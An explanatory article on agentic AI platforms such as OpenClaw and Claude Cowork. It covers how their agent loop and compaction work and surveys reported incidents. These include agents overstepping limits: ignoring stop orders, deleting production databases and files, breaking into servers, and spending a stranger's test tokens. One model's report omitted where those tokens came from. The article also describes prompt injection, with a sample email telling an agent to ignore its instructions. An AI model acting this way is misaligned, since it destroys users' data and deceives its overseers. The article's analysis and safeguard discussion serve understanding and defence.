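# Agentic AI platforms: how autonomous agents delete data, how prompt injection hijacks them, and what contains the damage

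## What can an agent platform do that a chatbot cannot?

An agentic AI platform is software that lets a language model act on a computer or an online account. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. With a chatbot, a person types a question, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An agent platform connects the same kind of model to files, email, web browsers and other programs, and carries out the actions the model requests. The model runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. A model that runs this way is called an agent.

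Two of these platforms reached a wide audience in early 2026. OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own machines and command through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Claude Cowork is a commercial product from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Both can work directly with a user's files, so they can sort hundreds of them or assemble a report overnight. That access also lets them delete the wrong files, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no such damage until somebody acts on it.

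### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and outputs text. The platform does everything else, including opening files.

The platform first gathers its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any saved notes, the conversation so far and the user's new message. It puts all of this into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details it needs, such as `read_file` with the location of a document. The platform carries out the request and adds the result to the context window as text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final reply to the user.

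OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, part of the project's technical documentation, describes the same order: the platform receives the message, assembles the context, runs inference (the computation that produces the model's output), executes tools and stores the record. Before running a tool call, the platform checks its form by comparing its details with the pattern the tool expects. If the model has written out a call as prose, the platform does not execute it and can prompt the model to issue it properly. Nor does it run a call that is cut off by the model's output limit. A correctly formed request to delete the wrong folder passes these checks. Owners who want a stricter check can install a plugin that inspects each call and blocks some of them.

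Tool results are added to the same context window as the user's request. When an agent opens an email from a stranger, the stranger's words appear alongside the user's instructions.

### Compaction and memory files

Each round of the loop adds text, and a long session eventually fills the context window. Platforms then replace the earlier parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. Ordinary chatbots do this too, and Anthropic added it to Claude's chats in November 2025, according to its *Release notes*. An agent, however, keeps taking actions after its instructions have been summarized.

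According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, routine compaction starts at 750,000 tokens for a model with a window of a million tokens. Tokens are fragments of words that average about four characters in English. The platform then asks a model, in a separate request, to summarize the older messages, and it keeps the most recent messages word for word.

The summary loses information because it is short and because the summarising model receives only part of a long conversation. OpenClaw gives the model at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens, so the summary of a 750,000-token session draws on roughly a twentieth of the text. Half of the allowance goes to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's own older messages (each cut to 2,000 characters), a tenth to the oldest messages, and the rest to samples from the messages in between. OpenClaw also cuts the middle out of long tool results.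 If the summarising request times out and no earlier attempt is usable, the platform may drop the older messages without a new summary, and later compactions do not restore them.

OpenClaw copies the current request from one summary to the next and keeps the whole conversation on disk, where a person or a search tool can still find it. But an instruction from three hours earlier, such as "check with me before you delete anything", may be missing from the text that reaches the model.

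The usual remedy is memory files, plain text files in which an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. The platform loads some of them when a session starts. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the platform has saved to disk. A file named `USER.md` holds the owner's preferences, `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. Anthropic explains in its documentation that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, reads similar instruction files named `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session. In Cowork, a user can attach instructions to a folder, and the agent can rewrite them on its own during a session, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

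A rule saved in memory is still only text that the model reads. OpenClaw's documentation states that memory "does not enforce policy" and refers owners to approval settings and sandboxing for firm limits.

VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, also warns that rules a user states only in chat may be lost during a long session, and that real safety needs permission gates and tool restrictions.

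### Skills, connectors and schedules

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a particular task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) divides a typical skill into a description that helps the agent find it, instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December, so that one skill can work on several platforms. Users can install skills written by strangers, and those skills may be malicious.

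A connector links the agent to an outside service such as Google Drive or Slack. It usually uses an access token, a digital key that lets a program act on an account with the rights the key grants. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. Anthropic also supports desktop extensions, which run on the user's computer and can access its file system, browsers and applications.

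Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides tools into read tools, which fetch content, and write tools, which make changes such as creating a calendar entry, deleting a file or running a command. According to Anthropic, the harm from any failure depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it may do. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026, when the company added write tools, which an administrator must switch on, to draft, send and organise email, change mailbox settings and edit stored files.

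Scheduled tasks run without a person having to start them. A user can ask once for a report every Monday, and the platform runs the loop at the set time, possibly with nobody watching. Anthropic advises users not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or open sensitive files.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the program on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. Anthropic then complained that the name infringed its trademark, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on January 27. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw. That same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for agents, which also drew attention to the program. By March 2, about 247,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had starred the project.

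Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit OpenClaw Foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026, with faster installation, a new interface and cloud sessions that several people can share. The sandbox, an enclosed environment for running untrusted code, is still off by default.

OpenClaw uses a separate language model chosen by its owner, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Its gateway receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and similar apps and routes them to the agent. The agent sends its assembled context to the model and carries out the model's tool calls on the owner's machine. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* recommends using a computer that stays on, such as an old desktop or a small rented server, and connects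 the agent to WhatsApp as a linked device.

The agent can reach the machine's files, command line, browser and applications. Wang and colleagues say this access is risky because a failure in the model's reasoning can lead to an operation on the host computer. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the program's use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing unauthorised data deletion among its reasons.

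### Claude Cowork

Cowork grew out of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), programmers had begun using Claude Code for much besides programming, and the company wanted a version for everyone else. The preview opened on January 12, 2026, to Max plan subscribers with Apple computers. Users gave the agent access to a folder, where it could read, edit and create files. Its code ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs apart from the real one.

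Anthropic has since expanded the product. It added scheduled tasks in February 2026. In March it added control from a phone and "computer use", in which the agent works from screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. General release followed in April, web and mobile versions in July, and a memory shared with ordinary chats in August. On September 16 Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chatbot, so that any conversation can become a task for the agent. Users with the merged version no longer see a choice between a chatbot and an agent. In October Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude works as what the company calls a proactive agent.

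Cowork now runs its commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Since October 6, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans start there even when the user is at a desktop computer. Tasks that use local files, local connectors, or the user's own browser or computer still require the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Anthropic notes that a session started on the desktop keeps running after the app closes but loses access to local files. Because commands now run in the cloud, Anthropic's servers process any local file that the agent opens.

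Cowork takes the most direct route to a task, trying connectors first, then a browser, and the screen only as a last resort, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*. Anthropic's safety guide says that Cowork asks for approval before permanently deleting files, but that this protection does not cover computer use, through which the agent can delete files outside the connected folders. The product page describes the protection less precisely, saying that deleting anything needs the user's approval. Cowork also has modes in which many actions run without asking the user, although Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says that nothing ships without the user's review.

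Other companies sell or give away similar software. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows* reported that Microsoft has adapted Cowork's technology for its Copilot assistant. Tencent and Z.ai have announced services that use OpenClaw. Nous Research offers Hermes Agent, and its *Agent Loop Internals* describes a loop that does much the same work as OpenClaw's, including compressing long histories.

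### "Tidy my inbox" in eight tool calls

Suppose a user connects an email account and types "tidy my inbox". The sequence of calls below is invented. Each call is an ordinary mailbox operation, though which ones are available would depend on the connector.

| Call | What the platform carries out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for messages older than 90 days; return 400 senders and subject lines | Reads only |
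| 2 | Open 50 messages whose purpose is unclear; return their full text | Reads only |
| 3 | Create a label named "Receipts" | Reversible: the user can remove the label |
| 4 | Apply the label to 38 messages | Reversible: the user can take it off again |
| 5 | Archive 210 newsletters | Reversible: the messages remain in the account |
| 6 | Move 90 old promotions to the trash | Reversible until the trash is empty |
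| 7 | Email a mailing list to cancel a subscription | Irreversible: the message has left the account |
| 8 | Empty the trash | Irreversible without a separate backup |

The user typed only three words and didn't specify whether "tidy" includes the last two calls. The model has to infer that from context, as a person would, though most people would probably ask before making the eighth call.

No one can judge the calls one at a time, either. The sixth call is harmless as long as the messages stay in the trash, but the eighth destroys them, along with anything the user had put in the trash before the agent started, which may include messages the agent never opened. The second call changes nothing in the mailbox, but it brings text from up to 50 outside senders into the context window, where that text can influence every later call.

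### Mistakes, overreach and hijacking

A mistaken action is an error within the task that the user set. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old promotions, and one of the 90 messages it deletes is an airline ticket that looks like an advertisement. The agent had permission to delete promotions but mistook the ticket for one. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned that the agent can delete files if instructed to and may misread the instruction.

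Overreach is an action that serves the user's task but exceeds what the user authorised. If the user wanted only labels and folders, emptying the trash is overreach, even if every message in it was worthless. Loose instructions make overreach more likely, as a case from February 2026 illustrates. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later found that it had created a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches, which he had not explicitly told it to do. This is Luo's own account, and his instructions were so broad that it is hard to tell exactly what he had authorised.

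Wang and colleagues define hijacking as an attack that redirects the agent from the user's original objective during a task. The most common method is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it received as data. Anthropic's safety guide gives the example of an email instructing the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. The guide lists two conditions for a successful attack: the agent can read content from outside the user's circle of trust, and it can take actions that could harm the user. The inbox task meets both conditions from the second call onward.

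If a log records only "empty the trash", any of the three failures could have caused the call. The agent may have confused the trash with another folder that the user wanted cleared, it may have treated a full trash as part of the mess, or it may have followed an instruction in one of the 50 messages to destroy the evidence of a fraud. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the user's exact instructions and everything that entered the context window before the call.

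## Why do agents delete data that nobody asked them to delete?

Hardly anyone who has lost data to an agent has published such a complete record. Usually there is only a social media post, a screenshot of the agent's apology and some press coverage. But users usually report what they asked for and which command the agent ran, and comparing the two often shows where the error occurred. In some cases, the user's restriction was no longer in the text the model was reading. In others, the agent broke a restriction that was still there, misjudged how much a command would affect, or used an address that looked like one folder but led to another. Nobody has reported an attacker in any of the incidents below, so they look like mistakes or overreach.

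### A lost restriction: Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, works on keeping AI systems to what people intend. In February 2026 she was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing out the inbox without waiting for her approval.

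Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot. One command in the screenshot searches the inbox for up to twenty messages. Another has a code comment describing it as the "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that is not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and told it again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes there.

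How much mail she lost is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages. *Incident 1542* (2026), in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms from AI systems, mentions only an attempt to delete emails. The comment in the screenshot refers to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them. She does not say in her quoted posts whether she did.

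Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in the process the agent "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is consistent with how the platform works. To see why the toy inbox gave no warning, suppose each message takes up 1,000 tokens once the agent opens it. Fifty messages would take up 50,000 tokens, which fits comfortably in a current model's context window. A thousand messages would take up a million tokens, well past the point at which OpenClaw now starts to compact, even for a model with a million-token window.

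With a small inbox, the platform doesn't need to summarize anything, so the restriction stays in the model's context word for word. Yue would have got the same result however many times she repeated her test. To find the fault, she would have needed a test inbox with as much text as the real one, or a model with a deliberately small context window.

A missing restriction is also harder to notice than a missing task. If a summary leaves out what the user wanted done, the agent has nothing to continue with and will probably ask. But if the summary leaves out only the instruction to wait, the agent still has the task, the progress so far and the list of messages to delete, which together look like a complete plan.

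A second possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. When another user suggested that Yue's agent had standing instructions of this kind, she answered that she had already deleted every such line she could find in its instruction files, but might have missed one. Both explanations could be true. OpenClaw supplies its standing instructions afresh, whereas a restriction typed in chat is kept only if the summary includes it, so the agent could have lost the order to wait while still being told to be proactive.

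Outsiders can't check either explanation. CoClaw, a community site about the program, points out that the public has Yue's posts and the coverage of them, but no session logs, full transcript of the prompts or post-mortem from the developers. OpenClaw's current safeguards, such as reserving part of the summarising model's input for the user's own older messages, may not have existed in the version she ran in February.

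The screenshot only partly shows why the messages from Yue's phone failed. The model can take a new message into account only when the platform next adds it to the context window and runs the model. If the platform holds new messages until the current turn ends, an agent in the middle of a long chain of tool calls receives them too late. Messages also have no effect on a command that is already running. For example, a script can trash mail in batches until none is left without further input from the model. The model may also have received Yue's orders and produced more delete commands anyway. Killing the processes worked regardless of how the model would have responded, because it ended the program that runs the loop.

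Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction. According to Windows Central, it also wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." The model can still break this rule, like any other rule in a memory file.

### A rule the agent had and broke: Replit

Replit's service builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, its coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Fortune). The agent later described its action as a "catastrophic failure on my part".

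The account came from the user, the software investor Jason Lemkin. He later said he had restored the data, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. In 2026, Windows Central described the case as a 12-day experiment in "vibe coding", in which a person builds software by instructing an AI instead of writing the code. It reported that the company's code base was lost, whereas Nolan reported in the month of the incident that a live database was lost.

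The freeze did not hold because a rule in a prompt only changes what the model is likely to produce. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text in the context window, and the surrounding software picks one, usually from among the most probable. Training has rewarded the model for following orders in that text, so an order to leave the live database alone makes the tokens of a delete command much less probable, but not impossible.

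The rule is one passage among many in the context window, and the other passages influence the same probabilities. They may include the task itself, an error message that seems to call for a reset, or the agent's own earlier note that a table is empty and can be deleted. Capital letters and repetition may strengthen the rule's influence, but the other passages still affect the output because the rule isn't held in a separate part of the model that could overrule them.

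Once the model has produced a valid delete command, the rule has no further effect, and the platform runs the command with whatever rights the agent holds. If the agent's database login is read-only, the model can still output a delete command, but the database server rejects it regardless of what the prompt contained.

A little arithmetic shows why a rule that has held for weeks may still fail. Let *p* be the chance that the agent breaks the rule at any one risky step, and *n* the number of such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

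1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a breach is about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. These values are invented, and real steps are not independent, because an agent that has misread a situation tends to keep misreading it in later steps. But the formula explains how a user can sincerely report that a rule works shortly before the agent breaks it.

In a second case, a user's order and a software restriction both failed. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a December 2025 incident involving Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order, then immediately ran more commands. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan, but a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug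 in how the mode enforced its limits.

Crane criticized prompt rules as "advisory, not enforcing" after a Cursor agent deleted his company's database.

### A guess about what a command will reach: PocketOS

Crane founded PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes. Crane's post and a reply from Railway, the company that hosted the database, agree on most of what followed:

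1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details in one place did not fit those in another.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its data.
3. To do this it needed an access token for Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
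4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also carried the right to delete volumes, including those of the production environment, the live service that customers use.
5. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands to the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identification number.
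6. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account this took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation about this.

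A model asked why it did something writes its answer from the text in its context window and has no record of its earlier computation to consult. It can report fairly reliably that it ran no check, because a check would appear in the command log. Its statement that it "guessed" is an interpretation added afterwards, though one that fits the commands. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab interprets them in much the same way, suggesting that the agent had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

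The request identified the volume by an ID beginning `3d2c42fb` and did not include the word "production", so nothing in it revealed the mistake. Abdelwahab says that a person knows production from staging even where the API treats them the same, but an agent often lacks that knowledge or has it wrong. A careful engineer would have looked up the volume first, and the agent could have done so with one more call.

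The PocketOS case is also relevant to the weakness of prompt rules, because PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions. But the rule that the agent quoted in its apology forbade only destructive git commands, such as a forced push, unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A person would readily extend the rule to cover the deletion, as the agent did in its apology. No one can tell whether the agent made that connection before it acted. For a prompt rule to work, the model has to recognize that the rule is relevant and then be influenced by it.

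Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, tied to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this one covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both can be partly right. A token tied to staging should not have been able to touch production. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of an account they cover, and he mentions none that allows only changes to domains. Finer permissions exist for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

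The agent used Railway's older API, which deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

#### What PocketOS lost

Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. He wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

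Some reports, including Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describe the data from the months since the old backup as permanently lost. But on April 27 Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes that post and calls the recovery "apparently in full". Abdelwahab's statement for Railway says without qualification that the customer is "back up with all their data".

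Both companies say PocketOS got its data back after about three days. Railway says the recovery was complete; Crane's post confirms the recovery but doesn't describe its extent. The undisputed harm is the disruption during those days, including the hours that the small company and its customers spent rebuilding records by hand.

Railway also gives a different account of the backups. Abdelwahab says the API call triggered a cascading deletion, which deletes an item and everything attached to it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. Railway also keeps separate copies off site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He does not say which copy the company used. But a customer who sees no backups and gets no answer for 30 hours effectively has no backups during that time.

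Other customers may not get the same outcome. In *Database Recovery*, a post on Railway's help forum, the user persone950 asked Railway to restore a production database that had been deleted by mistake and had no backup. Railway sent an automated reply that it does not recover data lost to user-initiated actions. Crane's post had spread widely by the time Railway recovered his data, but it is hard to know how much that helped.

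#### A live database in place of a disposable one

Three months later, another agent confused a production database with a test one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project, so this agent didn't have to search for a token. It was supposed to repair the schema, the database's structure of tables and columns. The database ran on Supabase, a hosting service, and the agent used Prisma, a program that keeps a database's schema consistent with the code that uses it.

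The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and lists the differences. To work out the structure that a series of past changes produces, Prisma can replay them in a disposable database, called a shadow database, which it empties first. The agent gave the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database, dropping all 22 tables.

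The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account comes from his own Reddit post, where he complained that the incident happened within ten minutes of his trying Claude Code. The database's entry, dated July 28, 2026, cites his post and two articles about the incident, but includes no logs or confirmation from Anthropic.

In this case, as at PocketOS, the command was valid and worked as designed, but one value was wrong. At PocketOS it was a volume number, and here it was a database address. A user skimming a list of commands for dangerous words would have stopped at `volumeDelete` but might well have let `diff` through.

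### An address that leads elsewhere: the 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer whom Claude addressed as Craig lost 48,218 files while Claude Code was working on what looked like a copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he was using it to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. He had asked for eleven repairs and told the agent to make each one by copying the relevant files, then changing and testing the copies, without touching the originals.

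The first ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to clear out an old test environment, called a mirror, and rebuild it. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another on the same computer. It looks like an ordinary folder but holds no files of its own. Developers can use junctions to avoid copying a large folder.

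Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction that points to `live\prices`. The paths `mirror\prices\2024.csv` and `live\prices\2024.csv` then lead to the same file, so a program that deletes it through the mirror path deletes the live file. Removing only the junction leaves the live files intact, but a program that follows the junction and deletes the contents destroys them.

According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on the case, the agent wrote its own clean-up script in the programming language Python. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer from one place in a file system to another. Windows treats junctions as distinct from symbolic links, so the safeguard missed them. Python has had a separate test for junctions only since version 3.12, released in 2023. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*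 reports a different fault, that the safeguard covered only the top level of the folder while the script continued into the levels below. The script may well have had both faults.

It ran for 103 seconds and deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live. The agent then wrote to the developer: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

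Yue's restriction had apparently disappeared, but his had not, and the agent had not plainly defied it. Every path the script processed began with the mirror folder, which the agent had good reason to clear. A person reading the script, or a filter that allowed deletions only inside `mirror`, could have approved it too. Either would have had to check where the 614 folders actually led to detect the danger.

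The developer kept the project's history in Git, which would normally let him restore deleted files. But Git stores that history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script deleted the contents stored there too. It left an index of 7,221 file names, so Git could list the files but not restore them. A copy of the history on another computer would have been safe, but the developer admitted he had no proper one.

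The Turkish report *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, from DonanımHaber, found no firm information on how many files the developer recovered. The whole account comes from his Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The post gave unusually exact figures that are consistent with each other, but no one outside has confirmed them.

Users of Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, have reported similar deletions on the company's developer forum. In *CRITICAL BUG*, one user writes that an agent wiped his computer's C: drive, which holds Windows. He says the agent was trying to delete one project's subfolder but misread the path and ran the command on the top level of the drive, and that Antigravity's default settings let the agent run such commands without supervision. The computer froze as Windows lost its files, and he had to reinstall the firmware, the basic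 software that starts a computer.

Google has not confirmed this account, and the diagnosis is the user's own. But this type of error is easy to make. If a script builds a path by joining `C:\` to a project name, and the name is empty, the path is just `C:\`. A command that deletes a folder and all its subfolders then starts at the top of the drive.

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a second forum user, Saw_Moe, quotes an agent's admission that it had tried to remove one conflicting folder and had deleted a web application's entire directory. The agent had used the Windows command `rd /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The quotation omits the path that followed the command, so readers can't tell whether the agent named the wrong folder or Windows interpreted the name differently. The agent said the command had been running for more than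 16 minutes. Someone replied on the forum to apologise and say that the company had passed the report to its internal teams.

Programmers make such mistakes too, and have long wiped their own drives by misplacing a space in a command. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes a case in which Claude deleted a developer's whole profile directory while trying to back it up, and attributed the deletion to a typo.

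### William Baude's lecture notes

That article is mainly about William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, who was using Claude for a task other than programming. He asked it to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message from the agent admitting that it had deleted the final syllabus for his current course and a year's worth of class notes "by accident". The page check had found one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of page 484, but the agent had not corrected it.

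The agent asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try again itself. He answered "WTF!!!!". According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he then recovered everything through Dropbox's version history and shared the story as a "useful public service announcement". The Chinese technology site IT之家 dates his post to November 6, 2026, in *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. When a reader asked what instruction he had really given, he repeated that he had asked for updated page numbers in old notes.

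Changing a page number does not require deleting a document, but a program may replace the old file with a corrected one, and if the replacement fails halfway, both can be lost. One small clue is that the agent reported removing all the 2023 class notes at the "top level" of a folder. That would fit a single command that matched files by name and location but targeted the wrong ones. It would fit equally well with a deliberate clean-up that the agent wrongly judged useful. Baude's screenshot does not identify the model, and he has not published the commands it ran. The agent said it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness", which does not explain why it happened.

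## Are these agents misaligned, mistaken or badly set up?

Baude's agent blamed its own carelessness. That is one of three explanations people offer when an agent does damage, and each calls for a different fix. An incompetent agent needs to get better at the work. If people set an agent up badly, by giving it permissions it didn't need or false information about the system, they need to change the set-up. A misaligned agent may be competent and still do things nobody allowed.

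Here, misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its user wants or has authorised. AI companies often use the term more broadly. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on its own models. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company counts any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. By that definition the agent that deleted Craig's 48,218 live files was misaligned, because he had told it to leave the originals alone. The broader definition may be sensible for deciding what to disclose, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores a limit from one that tries to respect the limit and fails.

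An agent can be misaligned in this sense without having a secret aim. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to do well on the test and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. An agent overreaches when its actions go too far. Misalignment is one possible cause, and another is that nobody told the agent where the limit was.

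### Three questions about an action

An investigator can first check whether the limit the agent crossed was in its context window when it made the tool call, or was obvious from the situation. If compaction had removed the instruction, as Yue believes happened to hers, the fault lies mainly with the platform.

It also matters whether the agent described the action as permitted, either in the reasoning it wrote beforehand or in its report to the user. An agent that treats an action as allowed because of a false belief has made a mistake. Misalignment is more likely if the agent recognises that it lacks permission and continues, or if it conceals what it did.

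If a competent person with the same information would have done the same thing, the fault is in the information or permissions the agent received. If a competent person would have checked first, and nothing suggests the agent disregarded a limit, the most likely explanation is incompetence.

The answer differs across some of Anthropic's own cases. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises several that the company disclosed in October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was filling in an online form and had instructions to stop before the final confirmation. It submitted the form several times because it expected another screen to follow. It knew the limit and apparently thought it was keeping to it, so this was a mistake. In another case, a university's scientific computing service kept returning an error.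 Claude Mythos Preview found a security hole that let it run commands on the university's server, and ran its calculation that way. A competent person would know that the error didn't give them permission to break into the server.

A third case was mostly bad set-up. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into machines provided for the purpose. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally broke its target, making the exercise impossible, and then tried eight times to quit, but the environment gave it no way to do so. It also had internet access, although its instructions stated that it had none. The model found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. A person who had been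 told that the network was sealed might have made the same mistake. But about 1% of the model's reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machine belonged to someone else, and a careful tester would have followed that up.

### The test tokens in someone else's wallet

OpenAI has described a case in which the record of the model's reasoning is unusually informative. On June 26, 2026, an internal model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype as part of its training. It had to deploy contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain) to Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers pay the deployment fee in test tokens, which have no monetary value and are usually available free from websites called faucets.

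The faucets didn't work for the model. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had "supplied no funded wallet" and had not given the model permission to spend money it found elsewhere. The model then turned to publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which wallet software computes an account's secret keys, so anyone who has the words can spend what the account holds. Some phrases are public because programmers use them in examples and tests.

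The model wrote a script that derived accounts from such phrases. It got 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens for the fee. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the reasoning that followed, in which the model questioned whether it could use the funds ethically, called them "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia tokens "valueless", and concluded "Fine." It spent the tokens and finished the deployment. Its final report did not mention where the tokens had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, three months later.

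None of the published quotations explicitly bans using other people's accounts, but the model raised the matter itself, so the limit was at least clear enough for it to ask about. It then treated the spending as permitted by considering whether the tokens had any value, which is a question about harm, instead of whether it was allowed to spend them. According to Engadget, OpenAI drew the same distinction in its report, where it said the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the account holder's consent.

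The best defence of the model is that a competent programmer might well have used the tokens too. They were worthless, and anyone who keeps tokens in an account with a public recovery phrase should expect them to disappear. That makes the spending look minor, but it does less to excuse leaving it out of the report. A client would certainly want to know if a contractor had paid their bill from a stranger's account, and would expect the contractor to mention it.

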